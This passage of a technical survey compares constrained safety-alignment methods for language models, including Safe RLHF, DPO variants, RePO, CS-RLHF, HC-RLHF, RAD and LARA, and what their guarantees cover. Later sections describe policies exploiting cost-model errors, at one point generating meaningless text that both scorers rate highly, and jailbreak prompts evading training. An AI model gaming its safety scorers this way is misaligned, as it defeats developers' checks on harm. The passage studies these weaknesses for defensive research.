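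A higher λ never raises the average cost, so a binary search can find the λ that brings the cost to the threshold d. In this example, if d is 0 and the search starts with the interval from 0 to 2, it first tries 1, where the cost is too low, and then 0.5, where the cost is too high, at 0.53. It keeps halving the interval and closes in on 0.9. Ten halvings fix λ to within 0.002. The search needs no step size and can't oscillate.

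Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, put this in terms of the dual problem. In the notation used here, the quantity to minimise is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\big((r - \lambda c)/\beta\big)\Big] + \lambda d$$

Its slope is d minus the average cost of π_λ, so it is lowest where the policy's average cost equals the budget d. This replaces a search over all the parameters of a network with a search for a single number, λ.

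The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small or λ is large, because nearly all the weight then falls on one or two of the sampled replies. It also can't go below the lowest cost in the sample, even if a trained policy could.

### Training on pairs of replies

Once λ is known, the developer still needs a network that behaves like π_λ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for ordinary preference training, gets there by using the formula in reverse. With λ at zero, rearranging it gives

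$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The standard model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two replies' rewards, and Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. If people preferred reply y₁ to reply y₂, training therefore lowers the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\Big)$$

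If people choose the first of two replies 88 per cent of the time, the corresponding reward gap is 2. With β at 1, the average loss is lowest when the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's is 7.4 times what it was under the reference model. The method is supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. It needs no reward model, and the policy generates no replies during training.

A budget complicates this because workers can't rank replies by r − λc. They can say which reply is more helpful and which is more harmful, but nobody knows λ when the workers compare the replies.

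### Finding λ between training runs, or before them

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, generate the missing labels by training a reward model and a cost model, as in Safe RLHF, and scoring both replies in every pair. For the current λ, they draw each pair's winner at random, with probabilities set by the difference in r − λc between the two replies, and run DPO on the relabelled pairs. Then they measure the new policy's average cost, update λ in the usual way and repeat. The threshold works as it does in Safe RLHF, but every change to λ requires new labels and more training.

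They tested this method, Constrained DPO, on Llama-2-7B with d at 0, using 2,000 prompts and five replies to each.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

With λ at 0.4, the policy used almost its whole budget and earned the most reward of the three that met the limit. Beaver-v1 stayed far below the limit, so its low reward partly reflects unused budget. The model with λ at 1 is a fairer comparison. It earned 2.5 points more reward than Beaver-v1, with 2.2 points more cost, but Beaver-v1 also started from a different model, Alpaca-7B. The costs behind the −0.58 average varied widely (±16.7). If they followed a bell curve, nearly half the replies would have scored above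 zero, meaning they were harmful.

Huang and colleagues avoid repeated training by calculating λ before they train the policy. They draw 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference model and calculate λ from the scored replies. They then train the policy once, using DPO on artificially labelled pairs. A developer can reuse these replies to calculate λ for a different threshold or β.

They also set the budget relative to the reference model instead of using an absolute threshold. The new policy's average cost must be lower than the reference model's by a chosen margin. Scores learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero, but moving it changes both averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same. However, if the reference model is very harmful, a policy that is 5 points better may still be quite harmful.

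Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with eight margins, and the safety improvement they calculated before training closely matched the improvement they measured afterwards. They used the same cost model for both figures, so the match shows that the optimisation worked, but not that people would find the replies safer. A second version of the method needs no scoring models. It trains one policy for helpfulness and one for safety, and scores each reply by the change in its probability. They left this version out of the test of whether the limit held.

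Li and colleagues object that the calculated λ is right for the ideal policy in the formula, which a neural network may not reach. If training falls short, a one-shot method does not correct λ afterwards. The close match on Alpaca-7B suggests the shortfall can be small, at least for a model of that size with one constraint.

### Methods that drop the adjustable budget

*Stepwise alignment* splits the exponential of (r − λc)/β into the exponential of r/β times the exponential of −c/(β/λ). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that a developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the resulting policy as the new reference model and train it for safety with a KL weight of β/λ. The order doesn't matter in theory, and each stage can use DPO or a similar method.

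This procedure doesn't use the threshold. The developer chooses β/λ and gets whatever average cost results, so in practice this is a fixed penalty. The released model used a ratio of 0.025, which with β at 0.1 makes λ equal to 4. Du and colleagues point out that the method's theoretical guarantee depends on how far the chosen λ is from the right one, which the method has no way to find.

Du and colleagues try to restore the budget. They also train a helpfulness policy first, then express the difference in cost between two replies in terms of the probabilities that the helpfulness policy and the new policy assign to them. They fit that expression to workers' harm comparisons. The original reference model cancels out of their loss, so for a given λ the method is DPO on harm comparisons, with the helpfulness policy as the reference and β/λ as the KL weight. This is the same as the second stage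 of stepwise alignment. Their main addition is a rule for setting λ, in which they estimate the new policy's cost, adjust λ, and train again.

Their theorem covers a policy picked at random from all the rounds, so, like the older guarantees, it doesn't cover the last policy. Their experiments depart further from the theory, because asking people about harm in every round would be expensive. One version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and so has no budget. The other starts from the model trained with λ fixed at 2, estimates cost with an existing cost model, and adjusts λ over 20 more training steps, which take less than an hour.

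On test prompts from the Safe RLHF data, the versions with λ at 2, 3 or 4 beat most competitors, including the basic stepwise method, but not Beaver-v3. Since they use the same loss as the stepwise method, their lead over it probably comes from the choice of λ, the learning rate or other settings.

The adaptive version lets a developer set a budget through the threshold d, but d seems hard to use. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 increased the average cost from −2.5 to 5.6 and the average reward from −12.3 to 1.7. The final scoring used a different cost model, so the costs needn't equal d, but a developer has little control if changing d by 0.2 changes the cost by 8 points. All four adaptive runs in this comparison had a higher cost than the version with λ fixed at 3, whose average cost was −10.6, and three also had a lower reward. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, in which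 the adaptive version did better than the fixed ones.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes both the threshold and the multiplier. It applies the safety limit to every reply, a stricter aim that Safe RLHF started from and then relaxed. If unsafe replies are forbidden outright, the best policy gives them zero probability and reweights the safe ones by reward. This requires the reference model to have some chance of giving a safe reply to every prompt.

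Each reply in the training data is labelled safe or unsafe. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO finds pairs in which people preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one and swaps them so that the safe reply wins. It then runs DPO with an extra margin on pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply. *BSO* notes that the margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. SafeDPO also leaves pairs of two unsafe replies unchanged, so the one people preferred still wins.

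SafeDPO trains only one network, so it needs the least compute of these methods. Kim and colleagues report nearly 100 per cent safety but acknowledge that the model becomes more conservative. SafeDPO has no threshold that a developer could loosen if the model is too cautious. Du and colleagues found SafeDPO weaker than their own method, but they left out a round of supervised fine-tuning that SafeDPO requires, so the comparison is not decisive.

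Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that a single safety score can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains unsafe in a few categories of harm. Their method restores limits by treating each category as a separate constraint with its own adaptive margin.

### What the guarantees cover

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the most explicit guarantees. Two groups of people compare the same pairs of replies, and training maximises the average score learned from one group while keeping the average score learned from the other above a minimum. The two scores could also come from comparisons on two criteria, such as safety and helpfulness.

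With N comparisons, the error in the learned scores shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. Latham and Moharrami bound how far the final policy can miss its limit because of that error. They also offer a cautious version of the method, which tightens the limit by the largest likely error and then finds λ by repeatedly halving the search range. With high probability, the resulting policy meets the original limit.

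They are unusually clear about how limited the guarantee is. It applies to an average over a known set of prompts, not to each prompt, each reply or a new mix of users. It assumes that the true scores are a weighted sum of known features of the text. It also assumes that one can calculate the policy's averages exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidate replies but not for free writing.

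Their experiment used the Safe RLHF data and reversed the usual roles, maximising safety subject to a minimum for helpfulness. The policy chose between two existing replies to each prompt and had to achieve 70 per cent of the possible gain in estimated helpfulness. It met that target on the test data and also improved the safety score. This shows that the search for λ works on real comparisons, but it doesn't test the guarantee, because the bound loosens exponentially as the scores' possible range grows. With this experiment's fitted values, the main formula would allow an error of up to 232 points in a score, while the entire gain in helpfulness was about 0.24.

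The table compares the designs.

| Method | What it trains | Where d enters | What theory promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Reward model, cost model and policy | Updates of λ between rounds | Nothing about the trained policy |
| One-shot dualisation | Two scoring models, or two preliminary policies, then the final policy | Calculation of λ before training | Average limit nearly met, if the scores are accurate and training reaches the ideal policy |
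| Stepwise alignment | Helpfulness policy, then final policy | Nowhere | Average limit nearly met, if the developer already knows the right λ |
| Primal-dual DPO | Helpfulness policy, then final policy | Updates of λ, in the adaptive version only | Average limit nearly met by a policy drawn at random from all rounds |
| SafeDPO | Final policy | Nowhere | The ideal policy gives no unsafe replies |
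| Latham and Moharrami | Two scoring models | Calculation of λ | Average limit met with high probability, for known prompts and a fixed list of replies |

### Choosing among a frozen model's replies

A developer can also use the formula without training the policy at all. Chittepu, Joshi, Chintala and Niekum do this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which appeared in July 2026. Their method, LARA, works as follows:

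1. The model writes 20 replies to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and a reward model and a cost model score them.
2. A binary search finds the λ at which the weighted average cost equals d.
3. The program repeats the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data, which takes about two minutes in all, and keeps a λ near the top of the range, at the 97.5th percentile. This allows for calibration prompts that differ from real ones.
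4. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes 20 replies and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc.

Changing the threshold requires only another search, whereas most of the methods above would need another training run. However, the system must generate 20 replies and compute 40 scores for every request, instead of generating one reply.

The researchers tried a range of thresholds on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters.

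| Threshold d | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

In these figures, λ acts as a shadow price. A limit of −3 doesn't restrict the model, so λ is zero. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten, because few of the sampled replies are much safer than those already chosen. At −5 the method fails, because it can only select from replies the frozen model generates.

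The best evidence for the method is that every solvable threshold held, but the theory is weaker. The formula picks a reply at random, with weights that depend on β, while LARA always takes the top one, so it only approximates the formula. The paper also proves that λ approaches the right value as the calibration data grow, but the error bound increases exponentially with the range of the scores, and 20 replies per prompt are far too few for it to guarantee anything. For methods that steer the model word by word, the researchers describe the calibrated λ as a heuristic.

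The thresholds also deserve some scepticism, because they were set to suit each model. In the main tests, d was −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, whose starting model was more harmful and needed a looser limit. Neither threshold indicates what share of replies is harmful, and by the paper's description the cost model learned only from comparisons, without the safety labels that gave Safe RLHF's scores a meaningful zero.

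### The dispute over the judges

For the main comparison on Llama, the researchers used 1,024 test prompts and a λ of 0.6. Two scoring models from the Safe RLHF project rated the replies. LARA had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods that leave the model frozen, but Safe RLHF had the best overall. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. With λ at 0, the chosen replies were highly harmful, and with λ at 2.0, they lost helpfulness for little gain in safety. The comparison on Qwen used a λ of 2.0 and only 256 prompts.

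The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the Llama replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini also rated Safe RLHF highest, which makes that the best-supported result in the paper. But its ratings of LARA's replies hardly changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2.0. If an independent judge's ratings barely reflect λ, the careful calibration may not matter much to users.

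To explain this, Chittepu and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating across all methods and values of λ. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.73 in GPT's ratings and 0.13 in those from the dedicated scoring models (1 means the two rise and fall in step, 0 means they have no linear relation). They conclude that GPT merges the two qualities into one general impression, which barely changes when a method trades one for the other. They therefore recommend the dedicated models for judging the trade-off.

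That could be right, but a low correlation doesn't make a judge accurate. The dedicated models closely resemble the ones LARA optimises, because they come from the project whose code the researchers built on and were trained on the same kind of separately labelled comparisons. If both sets of models wrongly give higher safety scores to replies with a particular feature, then picking the best of 20 replies will favour those replies, and the judge will score them too highly.

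GPT's helpfulness and safety scores may also be highly correlated for legitimate reasons. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern when GPT-4 rated their models, and suggested that it arose because the test prompts were safety-sensitive and GPT-4 tended to find safer models more helpful. When someone asks for help with a crime, a refusal that suggests a better alternative may deserve a high score for both. Some models are also both safer and more helpful than others, as human judges found Beaver-v3 to be when they compared it with Alpaca-7B.

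One of the paper's own results counts against its explanation. For a different method, which steers the model word by word, GPT's harmlessness rating improved steadily as λ rose, so GPT's ratings can reflect the effect of λ when the replies change enough. LARA's replies may have changed too little. By LARA's own cost model, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 lowered their average cost only from −3.50 to −4.13. Human ratings of the same replies, on prompts where a fuller answer is also riskier, would help to decide whether to trust GPT or the cost model, but the paper has none.

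## What a limit on average harm lets through

Suppose an assistant gives ten replies, and the cost model scores nine of them at −4 and one at +6. The average is −3, which meets the threshold that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds, even though one reply in ten is harmful. A single reply scored at −3 has a modelled 4.7 per cent chance of harm. Across these ten replies, the modelled chance averages 11.6 per cent, because it is 1.8 per cent for each of the nine and 99.8 per cent for the tenth.

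An average of −3 could even mean that half the replies score +6 and the other half score −12. If no score can fall below −12, an average of −3 guarantees only that at least a quarter of the replies are harmless. If scores have no lower limit, the harmless share can be as small as you like.

Offsetting of this kind needs negative scores, so a developer can prevent it by scoring every harmless reply at zero. A limit on the average still allows rare, severe harm, because a harm score of 1 on every tenth reply and a score of 1,000 on every ten-thousandth both average 0.1. It also allows harm to fall on one topic or one group of users. If 2 per cent of prompts are about self-harm, an assistant could answer all of those harmfully and everything else safely, and its violation rate would be 2 per cent.

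### Counting only the excess

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call offsetting "safety compensation". After Safe RLHF training, Llama-3.2-3B had an average harm score of −6.92, yet 23 per cent of its replies scored above zero. In another experiment, they started with a model whose average was already within the limit, although nearly half its replies were harmful. Further training with a limit on the average did little to make it safer.

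Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each score with its excess over zero:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r - \lambda \max(0, c)\,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the opening example, the average score is −3 but the average excess is 0.6, all of it from the harmful reply. After each batch, training adds a multiple of the average excess to λ. The excess is never negative, so λ can't fall, and RePO limits it to a preset cap. A language model nearly always has some chance of writing a harmful reply, so λ should reach the cap in a long enough run. RePO then applies a fixed penalty to the excess, weighted by the cap the developer chose.

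| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Harmless, by cost model | Harmless, by GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

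RePO improved safety without reducing the average reward. This makes sense, because a policy gains nothing under RePO by making a harmless reply more cautious. GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts from the cost model, so the two columns of percentages aren't directly comparable, but RePO does better in both.

The comparison with Safe RLHF does not seem to isolate the effect of the excess formula, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. RePO also reached a lower average cost, especially on Llama, and its λ can only rise, which puts more pressure on the policy. Safe RLHF with a stricter threshold might have closed part of the gap.

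### A penalty that switches off within the budget

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies the same idea to the average instead of to each reply. Leaving out the KL penalty, its method, CS-RLHF, solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big)$$

with λ fixed. In the opening example the average equals the threshold, so the penalty is zero, and this formula does nothing about offsetting.

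The new formula does make a fixed penalty much easier to choose. In the two-reply example without a KL penalty, an ordinary fixed penalty made the assistant give the risky reply either always or never. With the new formula, the developer maximises 1 + p − λ max(0, p − 0.10), and any λ above 1 makes 10 per cent the best rate. With the KL penalty, any λ of at least 3.197 does the same. The developer can therefore pick any number at least as large as the shadow price instead of having to find it.

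Setting λ too high still causes problems in practice. With λ at 30, every reply in the paper's test fell in the safe region, but many were much less helpful. The formula should remove the penalty once the policy is within its budget, but training estimates average harm from small batches. Errors in those estimates probably trigger the large penalty when the policy is already within budget, which pushes harm well below the limit.

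In CS-RLHF, only the cost model limits offsetting. It is a classifier that scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). A very safe reply can't score below 0, so it can't make up for a harmful one. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their average is the expected share of harmful replies. On that scale the opening example averages 0.116. The choice of d, the limit on the average, still matters. The paper treats a single reply as safe if it scores below 0.5, but setting d to 0.5 would allow half of all replies to score 1.

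This scale loses information about severity. A tactless remark and instructions for making nerve gas can both score close to 1, so rare, severe harm is harder to detect. The paper lists not grading harm by severity among its limitations.

The researchers tested the two changes separately, with people judging the replies.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
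| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model helped more than the new penalty, and the two together helped far more than either alone. The cost model needed only 2,500 labelled examples, while Safe RLHF used about 95,000 compared pairs. But the researchers took both the test prompts and the cost model's training data from their own collection. Under their labelling rules, any reply that could be used maliciously is unsafe, whatever the user wanted it for. A cost model trained on those rules has an advantage in a test that applies them.

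### Testing the average on new prompts

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts to test whether the trained policy also meets its limit on new ones. Their method, HC-RLHF, releases the trained model only if

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le d$$

Here C̄ is the average cost on m held-back prompts, s is the standard deviation of those costs, and t depends on the confidence required (about 1.28 for 90 per cent confidence). If the model fails the test, the program returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

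Suppose the limit is 0, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 test prompts, the left side is −0.05 and the model passes, but with 1,000 prompts it is +0.16 and the same model fails. The extra safety requires more data, and sometimes the developer has to reject a usable model.

To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF also trains against a stricter limit, which applies to the average harm score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This discourages harm scores that vary widely, although an unusually safe reply increases the standard deviation as much as an unusually harmful one.

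The test concerns only the average cost. Using more prompts makes the estimate of that average more precise, but the costs of individual replies vary as much as before. If the costs in the example followed a bell curve, 49 per cent of replies from the model that passed would score above zero. Zero has no clear meaning here, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons.

In 30 trials with a small model, a limit of 0 and a required confidence of 90 per cent, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit. A method that failed 10 per cent of the time would have a 4 per cent chance of no failures in 30 trials, so this is fair evidence for the claimed rate. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show that the test catches bad ones. The researchers also tried five limits, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and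 −12.

HC-RLHF showed no loss of helpfulness in a comparison with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. For helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF in 55 cases and Safe RLHF in 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF in 46 cases and Safe RLHF in 29.

### Limits on frequency and on the worst cases

A *chance constraint* limits how often something bad happens, for example by requiring that at most 5 per cent of replies have a cost above zero. Operations researchers have used such constraints since 1959. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures tail risk, the harm in the worst few per cent of cases, by averaging the cost of those cases.

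Suppose assistant A does mild harm, with a cost of 1, in 10 per cent of its replies. Assistant B does severe harm, with a cost of 10, in 1 per cent of its replies. All their other replies have a cost of 0.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of harmful replies | 10% | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10 |

Both assistants meet a limit of 0.1 on average harm. With a chance constraint of 5 per cent, B passes and A fails, because the constraint doesn't account for how bad each violation is. With a limit of 1.5 on CVaR for the worst 5 per cent, A passes and B fails. A developer who worries about both kinds of harm needs both the chance constraint and the CVaR limit, and has to decide separately what probability to tolerate.

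Tail limits also need more data. In a test of 4,000 prompts, CVaR for the worst 1 per cent rests on 40 replies.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to control the whole distribution of costs. Their method is called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). It sorts the costs of the new policy's replies, sorts those of the reference model's, and compares the two at each rank. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any rank, it is at least as safe in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*. In training, the constraint is

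$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Q(q) is the cost at rank q, so Q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. The weights w(q) set how much each rank counts, and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights cover the whole distribution. A weight of 10 on the worst tenth and zero elsewhere corresponds to CVaR for that tenth.

Despite its name, the constraint doesn't require dominance, because it adds up the improvements and ignores the ranks at which the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference model scores 0 on every reply, while the new policy scores −12 on nine replies out of ten and +20 on the tenth. With equal weights, the left side is 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, which satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments even though the worst tenth of replies is far more harmful than before. The new average is −8.8, so this policy would fail the limit of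 −10 that the researchers gave Safe RLHF for comparison.

With equal weights, the RAD constraint is looser than the limit on the average it replaces, because any policy that lowers the average by κ meets it, and so do some policies that don't. According to the paper, its guarantee requires the ignored ranks to contribute nothing, and in practice their contribution typically shrinks towards zero during training. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, the constraint rejects the policy in the example, because that policy brings no improvement there.

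The results on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over three runs, fit this analysis. By the cost model's scores, 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's replies were harmless, compared with 92 per cent for RAD with equal weights and 97 per cent with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst tenth, so which method was safer depended on whether the average or the tail was measured. The CVaR version was also less helpful, according to the reward model. Two versions with weights that rise smoothly towards the worst replies, one exponential and one power, reached about 96 per cent harmless and roughly matched Safe RLHF's helpfulness. A version that targeted only the 90th percentile did worst, at 88 per cent, and varied widely between runs.

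### Harm concentrated on one topic

None of these methods limits harm on a particular topic. Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF in eight categories, including privacy, crime and physical harm, and GPT-4 chose HC-RLHF's response at least as often as Safe RLHF's in each. The reported percentages imply 83 prompts in all, or about ten per category. Because the comparison is relative, it also doesn't show that either model is safe enough on privacy.

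The direct remedy is a separate limit for each harm category, as in the Cat-DPO method of Yang and colleagues. Testing those limits takes a lot of data. If a developer wants 90 per cent confidence that all 14 of Safe RLHF's harm categories are within their limits, it can test each one at 99.3 per cent confidence, which raises t from 1.28 to 2.45. If costs have the same spread in every category, matching the precision of one test with 4,000 prompts then takes about 14,600 prompts per category, or 205,000 altogether. Limits for groups of users are harder still, because the developer has to know which group each user belongs to.

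### When the cost score is wrong

All these remedies depend on the cost model, and its errors can matter more when low scores can't offset high ones. Suppose a harmless reply should score −1, but the cost model is equally likely to score it +2 or −4. The average score is still −1, but the average excess above zero is 1 instead of 0, so RePO would penalise the harmless reply.

Some cost-model errors are systematic. In one example from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The reply explains that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model rated the reply unsafe, apparently because of its vocabulary. On 1,000 replies from Safe RLHF's test data, that cost model flagged all 534 harmful replies but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones. The CS-RLHF cost model, trained on the same data for this comparison, missed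 8 harmful replies and flagged 22 harmless ones.

These figures give the older cost model an accuracy of 58 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 86 per cent that Dai and colleagues measured. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs.

The cost model may well react to keywords, but the paper's mathematical explanation for this is also doubtful. It argues that as replies are added, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of safety labels, so ranking pushes a safe reply's score above zero. In its example with five replies, one safe reply scores −0.9 and another, slightly more harmful, ends up at +0.1. But the loss that Dai and colleagues used has two label terms for every compared pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. With that loss, the same calculation gives the second reply a score of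 −0.45, which is still safe.

Optimisation makes scoring errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose each reply that a model writes to a dangerous request has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, very helpful and wrongly scored as safe. A program that picks the best-scoring of ten replies will find at least one such reply 9.6 per cent of the time, rising to 63 per cent with 100 replies. Reinforcement learning searches through far more. Peng and colleagues had to scale their training terms carefully to keep the policy from producing meaningless text to which both scoring models gave good scores.

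A moderate search can still be worthwhile. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested a best-of-ten rule on 80 prompts. A human expert judged 76 of the chosen replies safe with CS-RLHF and 49 with Safe RLHF. However, the paper's analysis finds that when scores contain errors, generating more candidates may stop bringing the choice closer to the best one.

The final test in HC-RLHF uses held-back prompts and the same cost model as training, so it can catch a policy that suits only its training prompts but not one that exploits the cost model. A limit on the tail has the same weakness, since a harmful reply with a low cost score never appears in the measured tail.

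### Prompts unlike those in training

The average rate of harm also depends on which prompts users send. Suppose a model replies harmfully to 1 per cent of ordinary prompts and to 60 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its training. If 1 per cent of prompts are jailbreaks, the overall rate is 1.6 per cent. If jailbreaks rise to 10 per cent, the rate is 6.9 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. A user who sends only jailbreaks gets a harmful reply 60 per cent of the time.

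Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, and that attackers may rephrase requests to escape detection. The resampling in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* can change the proportions of prompts already collected, but it can't add a kind of attack that nobody had thought of.

Results on hostile prompts are somewhat encouraging. CS-RLHF gave safe replies to 106 of 120 unseen jailbreaks and Safe RLHF to only 22, but the CS-RLHF cost model scored the replies. The RAD experiments used an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, and HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training. RAD with exponential weights won 28 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 20 per cent, with the rest tied. The CVaR version won 29 per cent and lost 25 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.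 With equal weights, RAD won 38 per cent and lost 40 per cent. Focusing on the tail may help a little against unfamiliar attacks, but the differences in the RAD tests are small.

### What "certified" covers

All the guarantees behind these methods concern the cost model's scores, not harm as people would judge it. They are narrower than the word "certified" suggests, which is that someone has checked the finished model and found it safe.

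| Method | What the theory promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| RePO | No reply to the given prompts scores above zero | Such a policy exists, training finds it, and λ has no cap |
| CS-RLHF, trained policy | The average score is at most d + ε | Training finds the best policy, and λ is large enough |
| CS-RLHF, best of several replies | The chosen reply scores at most d + ε | At least one candidate is within the limit, and λ is large enough |
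| HC-RLHF | With a chosen confidence, a released model's average score is at most d | The test average follows a bell curve, and the mix of prompts stays the same |
| RAD | The chosen risk measure is at least κ below the reference model's | The new policy is no worse at any rank that carries weight |

For CS-RLHF, "large enough" means a λ of at least R/ε, where rewards lie between −R and R. The theorem's proof also assumes that the best policy within the budget has an average reward of at least zero. Without that condition, λ has to be twice as large. Suppose R is 10 and λ is 30, one of the values the researchers tried. Then ε is a third, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a limit of 0.10 guarantees only that the average is at most 0.43. The researchers report that they chose λ by experiment, without using R. The theorem helps to explain why the method works, but it provides no guarantee about the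 trained model.

HC-RLHF comes closest to the ordinary meaning, because it tests the finished model. Its bell-curve assumption is usually reasonable for an average over thousands of prompts, but weakest for rare, severe harm. If one reply in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test of 4,000 prompts has a 67 per cent chance of containing none, in which case neither the average nor the standard deviation reflects the risk.

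The researchers also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works without assuming a bell curve but requires known limits on the scores. If scores can range from −30 to 30, the margin with 4,000 prompts is about 1.0, compared with 0.2 in the earlier example. A model therefore has to be considerably safer on average to pass.

A confidence level of 90 per cent means that, if the developer repeated the whole procedure many times, at most a tenth of the repetitions would end with the developer releasing a model whose average harm was over the limit. It doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the model's replies are safe.

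## When no violation is acceptable

A developer who accepts one tactless reply in a thousand may still want an assistant never to help with nerve gas. This amounts to setting the threshold d to zero, a limit that training with a multiplier can only approach. Developers who want a prohibition therefore use other methods, such as restricting individual actions, intercepting replies or writing rules. These methods also make errors, mostly because a program or a person has to decide whether an uncertain case falls under the prohibition.

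### As the threshold approaches zero

The table shows the two-reply example with the KL penalty at smaller budgets. Each tenfold cut in violations adds about 2.3 to λ. The last column gives the highest value of reward minus the KL penalty that the assistant can achieve under each budget.

| Budget | λ | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.197 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 5.595 | 0.373 |
| 0.1% | 7.907 | 0.316 |
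| One in a million | 14.816 | 0.307 |
| 0 | no finite value | 0.307 |

Cutting violations from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers performance by 0.359 points, while cutting them from 1 per cent to zero lowers it by only another 0.066. A complete ban therefore sacrifices fairly little extra performance here, but no finite penalty can enforce it, because the shadow price λ grows without limit as the budget nears zero. It does so because the KL penalty falls very steeply when a reply goes from impossible to rare.

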